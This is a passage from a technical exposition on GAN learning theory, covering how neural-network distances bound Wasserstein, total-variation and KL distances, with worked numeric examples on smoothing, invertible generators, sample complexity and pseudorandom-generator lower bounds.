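Going through W1 wastes some of what smoothing provides. With a smooth kernel, the smoothed φ has bounded derivatives of every order, and its Hölder norm for smoothness β is of order h^(−β). The theorem of Park and colleagues for ReLU units says that its gap is at most of order h^(−β)δ once β exceeds (d+3)/2. Balancing this against Bh^t gives a bound on total variation with an exponent as close as one likes to

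2t/(2t + d + 3)

In seven dimensions with one derivative, this is 1/6 rather than 1/10.

With all constants set to 1, bounding total variation by 0.1 in seven dimensions requires a neural-network distance of about 10^(−6) for t = 1 and 0.03 for t = 10. In 97 dimensions, the required distances are about 10^(−51) and 10^(−6). The last figure depends heavily on the constants, because a density confined to the unit ball in 97 dimensions has to rise and fall steeply. Integration by parts shows that its tenth derivatives contribute at least 3 × 10^13 to the smoothing error, even after the division by 10! in Taylor's formula. Putting this value into the bound, with the other constants still at 1, lowers the required distance from 10^(−6) to about 10^(−73).

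### How many samples total variation requires

A cleverer proof could not improve the exponent much, because distributions are hard to estimate in total variation by any method. No estimator converges in total variation for every distribution, by a theorem of Devroye and Györfi cited in *Limit Distribution for Smooth Total Variation and χ²-Divergence in High Dimensions* (2020). Smoothness makes estimation possible, and the minimax rate describes how fast the best estimator's error on the worst distribution in a class shrinks as the sample grows.

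Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, find this rate for densities on the unit cube with t square-integrable derivatives. They measure the error by the IPM over functions of smoothness β. With n samples, the rate is

n^(−min{1/2, (β+t)/(2t+d)})

W1 corresponds to β = 1. Total variation corresponds to β = 0, since its test functions only need to be bounded, and its rate is n^(−t/(2t+d)). Liang (2017) had proved the same lower bound, but his upper bound had exponent (β+t)/(2(β+t)+d). His two bounds agree when β = 0, and Singh and colleagues improve the upper bound to match the lower bound for other values of β.

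The table shows how many samples an error of 0.1 requires, with all constants set to 1.

| Derivatives of the density | W1, 7 dimensions | TV, 7 dimensions | W1, 97 dimensions | TV, 97 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^4 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^49 | 10^99 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 10 | 300 | 500 | 4 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^11 |

Smoothness helps with both distances, and the difference between them narrows as smoothness increases. But an estimator benefits only if it uses the smoothness. Singh and colleagues note that when d is above 2, the uniform distribution on the sample, which ignores smoothness, converges more slowly in W1 than a smoothed estimate.

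These rates also limit what a neural-network distance can guarantee. Suppose total variation were at most a constant times δ^γ for all pairs of densities in the class. Given n samples from P, one could estimate P by the density in the class with the smallest neural-network distance to the sample. If the discriminators have a sampling error of order 1/√n, the estimate's neural-network distance to P would also be of order 1/√n, so its total variation from P would be at most of order n^(−γ/2). No estimator converges faster than n^(−t/(2t+d)), so γ is at most 2t/(2t+d). The exponent for single ReLU units is 2t/(2t+d+3), so larger networks with a sampling error of the same order could improve it only slightly.

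Singh and colleagues prove that learning to generate samples, as a GAN does, is no easier in the minimax sense than estimating an explicit density, if the generator's own distribution belongs to the smooth class. Anyone with a good generator could draw as many samples as they liked and use them to estimate the density.

They also state a theorem for perfectly trained GANs, in which the discriminator needs on the order of ε^(−d/β) parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, for approximation accuracy ε. For W1 in seven dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is about 10^7 parameters. The number grows without limit as β approaches 0, and the theorem does not cover total variation.

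### Adding noise to both distributions

If the densities are not smooth, one can make them smooth by adding independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to the outputs of both P and Q. Write P_σ and Q_σ for the noisy versions. Two Gaussians with this standard deviation and centers x and y have total variation at most |x − y|/(σ√(2π)). Pairing the outputs of P and Q by the cheapest transport plan and averaging gives

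TV(P_σ, Q_σ) ≤ 0.4 · W1(P, Q)/σ

The same argument gives KL(P_σ||Q_σ) ≤ W2(P, Q)²/(2σ²), where W2 is the Wasserstein-2 distance. Neither bound requires assumptions about the densities of P and Q or depends on the dimension.

Both bounds concern only the noisy versions. In the sine example with k = 100, each ripple is 0.01 wide. Noise with σ = 0.01 blurs the ripples almost completely, and total variation falls from 0.32 to about 0.0016. The original distributions are as far apart as before. Closeness of the noisy versions does limit the original W1, because the noise moves a point by at most σ√d on average:

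W1(P, Q) ≤ W1(P_σ, Q_σ) + 2σ√d

No similar step leads back to the original total variation unless P and Q are themselves smooth. If they are, the argument is the kernel proof with a Gaussian kernel.

*Asymptotics of smoothed Wasserstein distances* (2020) shows that, as the noise grows, the limiting behavior of several distances between P and Q depends on the lowest order at which their moments differ. The ±1 coin and the standard normal distribution first differ at the fourth moment, so their KL divergence after smoothing is roughly 1/(12σ⁸) nats for large σ. At σ² = 10 this is less than 0.00001 nats, although the KL divergence without noise is infinite.

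Noise also makes the distance easier to estimate. *Asymptotic Guarantees for Generative Modeling* studies generators that minimize W1 between noisy versions of P and Q. This distance is still zero only when P equals Q, and its sampling error shrinks like 1/√n in every dimension, but the constant can be large. In the earlier example, two samples of a billion points from the Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions were at least 1.1 apart in W1. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves each point by about 0.32, so the noisy samples are still at least 0.47 apart. For an error of the form C/√n, C must therefore be at least 7,000.

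### Densities with a regular slope

Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels*, take a different approach and restrict the slope of the log density. They call a density regular if, for constants c₁ and c₂,

|∇ log p(x)| ≤ c₁|x| + c₂ at every x

The slope may grow with the distance from the origin, but no faster than linearly, as it does for a Gaussian. If P and Q both have regular densities with the same constants, and finite second moments, then

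J ≤ ( c₁√(E_P|X|²) + c₁√(E_Q|X|²) + 2c₂ ) · W2(P, Q)

To prove this, pair each output u of P with an output v of Q using the transport plan that attains W2. The log density changes between u and v by at most |u − v| times the average bound on its slope along the way. Averaging over all pairs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound in terms of W2 and the two second moments. W1 is not enough in general because the log density can be very steep between paired points far from the origin.

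For the standard normal distribution and a copy shifted by 0.1, the bound is 0.22 nats and the actual J is 0.01. The bound is linear in W2, while J in this example shrinks as the square of W2. Fine ripples of fixed height violate the condition for any fixed constants once k is large enough, because their log densities get steeper as k grows.

The same condition controls differential entropy, the average of −log p under P, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For regular densities, the entropy difference is at most half the right-hand side of the bound on J. Polyanskiy and Wu show that a bounded KL divergence does not control entropy. In 100 dimensions, let P be a Gaussian with variance 2 in each coordinate, and let Q be an equal mixture of P and a Gaussian with variance 1. Q has at least half the density of P everywhere, so the forward KL is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the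 entropies of P and Q differ by about 17 nats.

Adding Gaussian noise to any distribution with a finite average length makes it regular, with c₁ = 3/σ² and c₂ equal to 4/σ² times that average length. The resulting bound uses W2 between the noisy distributions, whereas the simpler bound W2²/(2σ²) uses W2 before the noise is added. The simpler bound is usually much better when the original distance is available. For example, suppose the outputs have a root-mean-square length of 1 in 100 dimensions, and σ is 0.1. The simpler bound guarantees J ≤ 0.1 if the original W2 is at most 0.03, while the bound for regular densities requires a noisy W2 of at most 0.00006.

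If all outputs have length at most R before the noise, W1 is enough. A calculation in Polyanskiy and Wu's paper shows that the slope of the noisy log density is −x/σ² plus a term of length at most R/σ². The first part is the same for P_σ and Q_σ and cancels in the log ratio, as the quadratic term did for mixtures of Gaussians. The log ratio therefore has slope at most 2R/σ², and

J(P_σ, Q_σ) ≤ (2R/σ²) · W1(P_σ, Q_σ)

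Point masses at R and −R on the line attain this bound. Without the noise, their KL divergence is infinite, as it is for distributions on separate thin surfaces. Bai and colleagues use Gaussian noise to handle generators whose outputs lie on such surfaces.

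## What changes if the generator is an invertible network?

The general bounds on W1 and total variation weaken quickly as the dimension grows, because they must cover every possible generator, including one that has memorized a sample. Distinguishing only among generators in one family can be much easier.

For example, cubic discriminators cannot distinguish the ±1 coin from the standard normal distribution, but a single quadratic is enough to control W1 when P and Q are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and t. In that case, W1 is about 0.80 · |t − 1|, and the quadratic f(x) = x² has a gap of |t² − 1| = (t + 1) · |t − 1|, which is larger than W1 whenever t ≠ 1.

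This is an instance of restricted approximability, the condition that Bai and colleagues introduced. A discriminator class has it for a given family if, for all P and Q in the family,

lower(W1(P, Q)) ≲ δ ≲ upper(W1(P, Q))

Here δ is the neural-network distance, "≲" means "at most a constant times", and "lower" and "upper" are increasing functions that equal 0 at 0. The left-hand inequality guarantees that W1 is small when δ is small. The right-hand one ensures that a generator close to the target in W1 also has a small δ. In most of the results, the upper function is proportional to W1, and the lower one is W1 raised to a power between 1 and 2. The power is 1 for Gaussians with single ReLU units, and 2 for mixtures of Gaussians with log-ratio discriminators.

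Even polynomial discriminators can control Wasserstein distance if the generator is restricted. *Making Method of Moments Great Again?* (2020) considers a family of generators in which each output coordinate's even moments, from the second to the 2r-th, give r equations that uniquely determine that coordinate's generator. Comparing moments across coordinates as well then yields a learned generator close to the target in Wasserstein distance, with high probability over the choice of target. Polynomials of any fixed degree still cannot distinguish some other distributions from the target, but those distributions lie outside the family.

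### Computing the density by running the network backwards

Invertible neural networks are the most general family for which Bai and colleagues prove a guarantee in KL. The generator G takes as input a vector z of d independent normal noise values. Each of its ℓ layers multiplies its input by a d × d weight matrix W_k and adds a bias, and every layer except the last then applies an activation function σ to each coordinate. If all the matrices are invertible and σ is strictly increasing, one can recover z from an output x by undoing the layers in reverse order. The inverse G⁻¹ is therefore also a network with ℓ layers, with activation function σ⁻¹.

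The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the generator's outputs:

log q(x) = log φ(G⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here φ is the density of the noise, and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of G⁻¹ at x. Its determinant measures how much G⁻¹ expands volume near x. Where the generator squeezes many noise values into a small region, G⁻¹ expands that region, and the output density there is high.

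The first term is easy to compute. If noise value i has standard deviation s_i, it equals −½ Σ (z_i/s_i)² plus a constant, so one extra layer of squares on top of the inverse network is enough. (The published lemma prints this term with a plus sign, but the proof has the correct minus sign.)

The second term looks harder, because it involves the determinant of a large matrix that changes with x. But the chain rule splits this matrix into simple factors:

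J(x) = W₁⁻¹ D₂(x) W₂⁻¹ D₃(x) ⋯ D_ℓ(x) W_ℓ⁻¹

Each D_k(x) is a diagonal matrix. Its entries are the slopes of σ⁻¹ at the values h_k,i(x) that the inverse network computes on its way from x to z. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

log |det J(x)| = − Σ log |det W_k| + Σ log (σ⁻¹)′(h_k,i(x))

The first sum does not depend on x, so a single output bias accounts for it, whatever the weight matrices are. To compute the second sum, the network only has to apply log (σ⁻¹)′ to values that the inverse network has already computed and add the results.

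A network with at most ℓ + 1 layers and on the order of ℓd² parameters can therefore compute log q exactly. For any two members p and q of the family, subtracting two such networks gives a network with at most ℓ + 2 layers that computes log p − log q. Bai and colleagues use all these differences as discriminators.

In one dimension, let G leave positive noise unchanged and halve negative noise. With standard normal noise,

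log q(x) = −x²/2 + c for x > 0

log q(x) = −2x² + log 2 + c for x < 0

The log 2 comes from the determinant, because G squeezes the negative half of the noise into half the space, which doubles its density. The log density therefore jumps by log 2 ≈ 0.69 at 0, so it is not Lipschitz. Smoothing the kink in the activation function removes the jump.

### The conditions and the guarantee

The theorem makes these assumptions about every generator in the family:

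- Every weight matrix is square and invertible, and neither the matrix nor its inverse stretches any vector by more than a factor R.
- The biases have bounded length.
- The activation function is 0 at 0, its slope lies between a positive minimum and 1, and the logarithm of its inverse's slope changes at a bounded rate.
- Every noise value has a standard deviation between s and 1, for some positive s.

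An ordinary ReLU violates the third condition because it sends all negative numbers to 0 and so can't be inverted. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope on the negative side, satisfies the condition. The fourth condition allows some noise values to be much smaller than others. If k of them have standard deviation 1 and the rest have standard deviation s, the outputs lie in a layer of thickness of order s around a curved k-dimensional surface. Some restriction on the generator seems necessary, since unrestricted networks can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient discriminator can detect.

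Under these conditions, and if P also belongs to the family, Bai and colleagues prove that

W1(P, Q)² ≲ KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P) ≤ δ ≲ (√d/s²) · ( W1(P, Q) + d · e^(−10d) )

The middle inequality, J ≤ δ, follows from the log-ratio identity because log p − log q is now a discriminator. This step requires realizability, since the discriminators can compute log p only if P comes from the family.

The inequality on the left is the transport inequality. Since each matrix stretches vectors by at most R and the activation function stretches nothing, G has Lipschitz constant at most R^ℓ. Its outputs are therefore sub-Gaussian, which gives

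W1² ≤ R^(2ℓ) · J

A theorem of Gozlan gives the same bound for the Wasserstein-2 distance. The "≲" in the bound omits a factor of R^(2ℓ), which grows exponentially with depth. With R = 2 and five layers, this factor is 1,024, so guaranteeing a W1 of at most 0.1 requires δ to be at most about 0.00001, rather than 0.01 without the factor.

The right side of the bound depends on how steep the discriminators are. The quadratic term in the log density has a slope of order |x|/s², and a typical output has length of order √d, so the slope at a typical output is of order √d/s². The discriminators are steeper farther out, but outputs there are so rare that they contribute only the last term. In 100 dimensions, e^(−10d) is e^(−1000).

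The two ends of the chain are far apart. With d = 100, s = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, a W1 of 0.1 is compatible with any δ from 0.01 to 100. Some of this range is real, because KL is much more sensitive to errors in directions where the noise has a small standard deviation. Suppose that G outputs its noise unchanged, and that Q is P shifted by 0.1. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in the direction of the shift, J is 0.01, which equals W1². If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, J is 1, although W1 is still 0.1.

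The square on W1 may also make the bound looser than necessary. The proof uses only one discriminator, the log ratio of P and Q, which becomes flatter as Q approaches P. But the class also contains the log ratios of all other pairs in the family, some of which stay steep. In the example with standard deviation 1, suppose the biases allow shifts of up to 1 in either direction. The log ratio of the two most distant members has slope 2, so its gap between P and Q is 0.2. For such shifts δ is at least 2 · W1, so a δ of 0.2 guarantees that W1 is at most 0.1. Bai and colleagues do not prove such a linear bound for nonlinear networks.

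The guarantee covers distributions far more complicated than a Gaussian. Even with invertible layers, Q can have exponentially many separate peaks. If the peaks are well separated compared with W1, a generator with a small δ has to produce most of them.

### How many samples the guarantee needs

The discriminators have a limited number of parameters, so their averages over a sample converge at the usual rate. For n samples, Bai and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity, and with it the sampling error, by a constant times

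√( d⁴ log n / (s⁴ n) )

provided that n is at least of order d and of order s⁻⁸ log(1/s). The expression is a product of two simpler ones. A class with about d² parameters has a sampling error of order d√(log n/n) if its outputs are of order 1. The outputs here can be as large as d/s², which supplies the remaining factor.

With d = 100, s = 0.1 and the constants set to 1, d⁴/s⁴ is 10^12, and an error of 0.1 requires n = 10^14 · log n, or about 4 × 10^15 samples. The error limits J directly but limits W1 only through the square root of the error, so a small W1 requires more samples. In the last row of the table, limiting J to 0.00002 nats ensures that the event with probability one in a million under P has probability at most ten in a million under Q.

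| Guarantee, if training is perfect | Allowed sampling error | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| J ≤ 0.1 nats | 0.1 | 4 × 10^15 |
| W1 ≤ 0.1 | 0.01 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Q(E) ≤ 10 in a million | 0.00002 | 10^23 |

The number of samples now grows polynomially with the dimension instead of exponentially, so it is far smaller than the roughly 10^100 needed to estimate W1 in 100 dimensions without any assumption about the generator. But 10^15 samples is still impractical for most purposes, and the depth-dependent constants would increase the number further.

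These upper bounds may be too high, because the factor d/s² comes from discriminators whose parameters are badly wrong. Such a discriminator may compute noise values near 1 where the true standard deviation is 0.1, and each of these adds about 50 to the sum ½ Σ (z_i/s_i)². Over 100 coordinates, the sum reaches about 5,000. With the correct parameters, it averages 50 and typically varies by about 7. A proof restricted to discriminators close to the true log ratio might show that far fewer samples are enough.

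Perfect training is a further assumption. Without it, W1 is bounded by a constant times the square root of the sum of the sampling error and the training error. The training error is the average distance between the training data and fresh samples from the generator, as measured by the best discriminator in the class. Bai and colleagues leave open how to make the training error small efficiently.

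### Generators with low-dimensional output

The theorem requires s to be positive. If some noise values are exactly 0, or if G maps k noise values to d > k outputs, the outputs fill a k-dimensional surface and have no density. Two different generators usually produce different surfaces, so both KL divergences are infinite and the log ratio is useless as a discriminator.

Bai and colleagues handle this case by adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation β to the outputs of both P and Q. The noisy distributions, P_β and Q_β, do have densities, but these no longer follow from the change-of-variables formula. To find the density at a point x, one has to integrate over every z that could have led there:

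q_β(x) ∝ ∫ exp( −|z|² − |G(z) − x|²/β² ) dz

When β is small, nearly all of the integral comes from the neighborhood of a single z. The discriminator network first estimates this z by approximately inverting each layer with a least-squares fit. It then applies Laplace's method, which computes the first and second derivatives of the exponent at the estimate, uses them to replace the exponent with a quadratic, and integrates the result one direction at a time. The network's size is polynomial in d and 1/β, and at typical outputs its error in the log density is of order β log(1/β).

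At other points the network may miss part of the integral, but then it can only underestimate the density. This doesn't break the proof, because underestimating log q_β at some outputs of P increases log p_β − log q_β, which makes P and Q appear farther apart than they are.

The distance that results is

δ̃(P, Q) = the smallest value, over small β, of √( δ(P_β, Q_β) + β log(1/β) )

(The published definition allows every β ≥ 0. At β = 1, however, the second term vanishes although the noise is large, so the argument needs a small β.) The noise changes W1 by at most a constant times β, and the transport inequality bounds the W1 between the noisy distributions by a multiple of √J. Apart from the approximation error, J is at most δ(P_β, Q_β). Together these steps give

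W1(P, Q) ≲ δ̃(P, Q)

To see the effect of β, suppose P spreads normal noise along a line in the plane and Q does the same along a parallel line 0.01 away. W1 is 0.01, and after smoothing J is (0.01/β)². J is 100 nats at β = 0.001 and only 0.01 nats at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.1 the penalty β log(1/β) is 0.23. If J is used in place of the neural-network distance, the best compromise is near β = 0.046, where δ̃ is about 0.43. The bound on W1 holds, but it is more than 40 times the true value.

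In the other direction, Bai and colleagues state that δ̃ is at most a polynomial in d times W1^(1/6), plus a term that is exponentially small in d. The printed proof gives a weaker exponent. The discriminators have slopes of up to order β⁻⁴, so δ(P_β, Q_β) is at most of order β⁻⁴ · W1. The proof then sets β = W1^(1/6), which makes the penalty the larger term, and after the square root the bound is of order W1^(1/12), up to a logarithmic factor. The best choice, β = W1^(1/5), improves the exponent to 1/10. The weaker exponent affects only how small δ̃ becomes for a good generator, and a small δ̃ still guarantees a small W1.

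But the discriminators may have to be extremely steep. With constants set to 1, a guarantee of W1 ≤ 0.1 needs δ(P_β, Q_β) + β log(1/β) ≤ 0.01. If each term is 0.005, β is about 0.0007 and β⁻⁴ is about 4 × 10^12. Bai and colleagues state that the sampling error is a polynomial in d times √(log n/n), but they do not work out the polynomial. Realizability matters as before because the networks have to approximate the log density of P_β as well as that of Q_β. The target must therefore come from a generator with k noise values that meets the same limits on its derivatives.

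### Matching the discriminator to the generator

The central idea, choosing discriminators that can compute the generators' log ratios, does not depend on bounded weights. Liang's *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (2018) drops that condition and bounds total variation directly. For a perfectly trained GAN with bounded discriminators, the average of TV² is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the discriminators' worst-case error, over all generators in the family, in approximating the log ratio between the target and the generator. The second depends on how well the best generator fits the target. The third is the sampling error, which grows with the complexity of both networks.

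Enlarging the generator family can improve the fit but make the log ratios harder to approximate, as in the KL bound of Zhang and colleagues, so Liang recommends choosing the generator and discriminator networks together. If the discriminators include all the log ratios, the approximation error is 0. If the generator family also contains the target distribution, the best generator has no error, and only the sampling error remains.

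He applies this to leaky ReLU generators with invertible weight matrices of any size. The noise is uniform on the unit cube, and the discriminators have two more layers than the generator. Up to a constant, the average of TV² is at most

√( d²ℓ² log(dℓ) · log n / n )

if the generator supplies at least as many samples as the target. Depth enters only as a power. With d = 100, five layers and a constant of 1, a total variation of 0.1 would take about 4 × 10^11 samples.

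However, this result has a gap when the noise fills a cube. The outputs then fill a distorted cube whose position depends on the weights, and Liang's formula for the log density leaves this out. For example, in one dimension with a single layer, P can be uniform from 0 to 1 and Q uniform from 0.1 to 1.1. The formula makes both log densities constant, so their difference has the same mean under P and Q. But total variation is 0.1, and both KL divergences are infinite. Gaussian noise avoids the problem because it gives every generator a positive density everywhere.

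The sample size is probably also too low. The bound assumes a fixed limit on the discriminators' outputs, but each hidden unit can change the log density by log(1/a), where a is the leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs. With a = ½ and four hidden layers of 100 units, log ratios can reach 277. If the sampling error grows in proportion, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of up to 277², or about 77,000.

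### Invertibility and memorized samples

Invertibility also rules out the memorized sample directly. Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, study generators that map uniform noise on a k-dimensional cube into a space of any higher dimension. They require a left inverse, meaning a function h that recovers the noise from the output, with Lipschitz constant at most H. Such a generator never reproduces a training example exactly, because only a single noise value leads to any given output. For every distribution Q′ on the n training examples, they also prove that

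W1(Q, Q′) ≥ 1 / ( 2H · (1 + (2V_k n)^(1/k)) )

where V_k is the volume of the unit ball in k dimensions. To see why, consider the outputs that lie within t of some training example. Applying h puts their noise values within Ht of n fixed points, and balls of that radius have a total volume of at most n · V_k · (Ht)^k. If t is small enough, this is less than half of the cube, so more than half of the outputs are farther than t from every training example.

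With H = 1 and a million training examples, the bound is 0.046 for k = 7 and 0.34 for k = 97. It holds for any training data, so it does not require realizability. But it covers only the generator's distance from the sample, not its distance from P. Vardanyan and colleagues prove a separate bound on the distance from P, of order n^(−1/k), which no method can improve. Their main example trains on W1 instead of a neural-network distance, so it keeps the slow rate of W1. The number of output coordinates does not affect either rate.

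In practice, a penalty on the average error of the best h replaces the strict requirement, and it resembles the penalties used to train autoencoders. A generator that produces only a few different outputs has an infinite H, since no continuous function can recover the noise from them.

In the more recent *VINA*, Shekhar, Acharya and colleagues (2026) analyze invertible networks that map data to noise. They train a network T so that, for data X, T(X) has nearly the same distribution as the chosen noise Z, and then generate new data as T⁻¹(Z). A second network, the critic, measures the remaining difference with a formula like that for an IPM or an f-GAN. The KL between T(X) and Z equals the KL between X and T⁻¹(Z), because an invertible map does not change density ratios. W1 can grow when mapping noise back to data, by as much as a factor of the Lipschitz constant of T⁻¹.

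Shekhar and colleagues convert the training loss into a high-probability bound on W1 under four kinds of assumptions. First, some T in the class must turn the data exactly into the chosen noise (realizability). Second, the critics must be rich enough, a condition that invertibility does not remove. Third, the sampling error must shrink uniformly over the class. Fourth, the distributions must have enough finite moments. This last assumption is weaker than that of Hagemann and Neumayer (2021), whose analysis of related networks required bounded inputs and outputs and so excluded Gaussian noise. Shekhar and colleagues verify all the conditions for one practical architecture, the invertible residual network, with critics from a kernel class.

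### Targets outside the family

Without realizability, meaning that the target is outside the generator's family, the guarantee for invertible generators can fail completely, even if the generator meets every condition in the theorem. In one dimension, a single-layer generator produces exactly the normal distributions, and the matching discriminators are differences of normal log densities, which are quadratic. Suppose the target P takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. As before, every quadratic has the same expectation under P and the standard normal distribution, so training would settle on the standard normal, although its W1 distance from P is 0.535.

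*Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) also raises this limitation and notes that the approach does not specify how many samples are needed to estimate a general distribution. Bai and colleagues themselves infer from experiments with Flow-GAN, an earlier invertible generator, that an invertible network cannot generate real data.

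An approximate match is enough if it is very close. Suppose that some member P′ of the family is within η of P in W1, and that P has similarly light tails. The neural-network distance between P′ and Q is at most the one between P and Q plus the one between P and P′. The latter is at most of order (√d/s²) · η, by the right-hand end of the theorem's chain of inequalities. Applying the guarantee to P′ and Q gives

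W1(P, Q) ≲ η + √( δ(P, Q) + (√d/s²) · η )

With d = 100, s = 0.1 and constants set to 1, η must be at most about 0.00001 to keep the bound near 0.1, even if δ is 0. With s = 0.01, it must be at most 0.0000001. Smaller noise lets the family fit data that lie close to a thin surface, but it makes the discriminators steeper, so the same misfit loosens the bound more.

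## Does a larger discriminator always close the gap?

The guarantee for invertible generators uses discriminators that are slightly deeper than the generator and can compute every log-density ratio in the family. The finite-list example of Arora and colleagues does not rule out that a discriminator much larger than the generator would also close the gap for other generators, because the network that produces the list is larger than the discriminators that fail to detect it.

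A larger discriminator can close the gap if its size is unlimited, because large enough networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, note that these networks may have to be exponentially large. For an accuracy of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, the parameter count given by Singh and colleagues is about 10^100.

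Chen and colleagues therefore study discriminators of polynomial size, whose number of units grows no faster than some fixed power of m, such as m² or m^10, where m is the number of noise values. They conclude that, if a standard but unproved assumption from cryptography holds, such discriminators do not control W1, even when they are far larger than the generator.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic function G that turns m random bits, called the seed, into a longer string of d bits. An efficient test takes a string and returns yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of returning yes on an output of G and on d fair coin flips. G is pseudorandom if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning that for every k, the advantage falls below 1/m^k once m is large enough. In other words, the IPM over efficient tests is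 negligible.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the equivalent condition that no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

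Suppose the seed has 100 bits and the output has 200. Let P be uniform on all 200-bit strings, and let Q be the distribution of G's outputs. There are only 2^100 seeds, so the set A of possible outputs has at most 2^100 members, out of 2^200 strings. Then Q(A) = 1 and P(A) ≤ 2^(−100), which gives

TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − 2^(−100)

The forward KL is infinite, because P gives positive probability to strings that G never produces. For the reverse KL, log p is −200 ln 2 at every string. The average of log q under Q is at least −100 ln 2, since a 100-bit seed cannot supply more than 100 bits of entropy. Hence

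KL(Q||P) ≥ 200 ln 2 − 100 ln 2 = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69 nats

W1 is also large if we write each bit as +1 or −1 and use Euclidean distance. Counting the strings near each member of A shows that at least 98% of all strings differ from every possible output in 22 or more places. Changing 22 bits moves a string by 2√22 ≈ 9.4, so W1 is at least 9.2. For comparison, two random strings are typically about 20 apart.

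These bounds hold for every function from 100 bits to 200, pseudorandom or not, and some network always separates P from Q. For each possible output s, it needs one ReLU unit, max(0, s · x − 199), which equals 1 if x = s and 0 for every other string. The sum of these units is the indicator of A, which has probability 1 under Q and at most 10^(−30) under P. This network can need 2^100 units, or about 10^30, and if G is pseudorandom, no efficient test can replace it.

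### From random bits to a GAN

Chen and colleagues extend this example to ordinary GANs. Their target P is the distribution produced by passing uniform noise through a ReLU network with constant depth, polynomial size and a polynomial Lipschitz constant. They prove that if a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists and P is sufficiently spread out, another constant-depth ReLU generator of polynomial size produces a distribution Q that is at least a fixed W1 distance from P. For this Q, every ReLU discriminator of polynomial depth, size and Lipschitz constant still has nearly the same average output on P and Q.

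The gap concerns the exact averages under P and Q, so sampling error does not cause it. A small network produces the target exactly, so the gap does not come from a poor fit between the target and the available generators either. The result also allows discriminators that are far deeper and larger than the generator.

The proof starts with k-local functions, in which each output bit depends on at most k seed bits and k stays fixed as the seed grows. Chen and colleagues assume that, for some k and some c > 1, a k-local pseudorandom generator stretches m bits to at least m^c bits. The leading candidate is a construction Goldreich proposed in 2000. It picks k seed positions at random for each output bit, then applies the same fixed function, called the predicate, to the seed bits at those positions. The positions and the predicate are public, and only the seed is secret.

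A popular predicate is Tri-Sum-And, which uses five bits:

y = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₄ AND x₅)

The symbol ⊕ means addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Without the AND, each output bit would be a plain sum of seed bits. With 100 seed bits and 200 output bits, at least 100 independent combinations of output bits would always sum to 0, while a random string satisfies each equation only half the time. Gaussian elimination would find these equations, and a small network could check one of them. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also cites earlier proofs that efficient tests break every 3-local generator with at least 4 times as many output bits as seed bits, and every 4-local one with at least 24 times as many. Five is therefore the smallest locality that can work for outputs that long.

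Local functions are easy to build from ReLU units. If −1 stands for the bit 1 and +1 for the bit 0, the operation ⊕ becomes multiplication, and the product of two bits is

x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1

where |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). Repeating this step gives longer products, and every function of k bits is a weighted sum of products. Tri-Sum-And, for example, is

½ (x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₅ − x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅)

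In general, k layers and on the order of k · 2^k units are enough for each output bit, however long the seed is. This is why Chen and colleagues need local generators. Converting an arbitrary pseudorandom generator into a network could make its Lipschitz constant exponential in its depth, which would exceed the limit on the discriminators' Lipschitz constants.

The cryptographic assumption concerns yes-or-no tests, while a discriminator outputs a number. Suppose some discriminator f had a noticeably different average on G's outputs than on random bits. That difference is the integral, over all thresholds t, of the difference between the two probabilities that f exceeds t. A Lipschitz f has a limited range on strings of bits, so the probabilities also differ noticeably at some threshold. Computing f and checking whether it exceeds that threshold would then be an efficient yes-or-no test that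 distinguishes G's outputs from random bits, contradicting the assumption.

To move from random bits to a continuous target, Chen and colleagues read each block of n pseudorandom bits as a binary fraction, which approximates a uniform number between 0 and 1 to within 2^(−n) (about 0.001 for ten bits). They then feed these numbers into the network that defines the target. If a discriminator could separate the results from real samples of P, combining it with these two steps would give a network that could tell the pseudorandom bits from truly random ones. That combined network would still have polynomial size, so it cannot exist.

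The network can turn an m-bit seed into at most 2^m different points, however long its output is. Chen and colleagues call P diverse if every distribution on at most 2^m points is at least a fixed W1 distance from P. For example, the uniform distribution on the unit cube in 100 dimensions is diverse for m = 100. Balls of radius 1 around any 2^100 points cover less than one ten-millionth of the cube, so every distribution on those points is at least 0.999 from uniform in W1. Chen and colleagues prove that the outputs of random leaky ReLU networks are also diverse if each layer is at least 10% wider than the one before.

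A GAN usually starts from normal noise rather than random bits. A steep ramp function that equals −1 below −ξ and +1 above ξ turns a normal value into a fair ±1 bit unless the value falls between −ξ and ξ. With 100 noise values and ξ = 0.0001, the chance that any of them falls in that interval is at most 0.8%. So if ξ is small enough, the output distribution changes little in W1 and remains far from the target.

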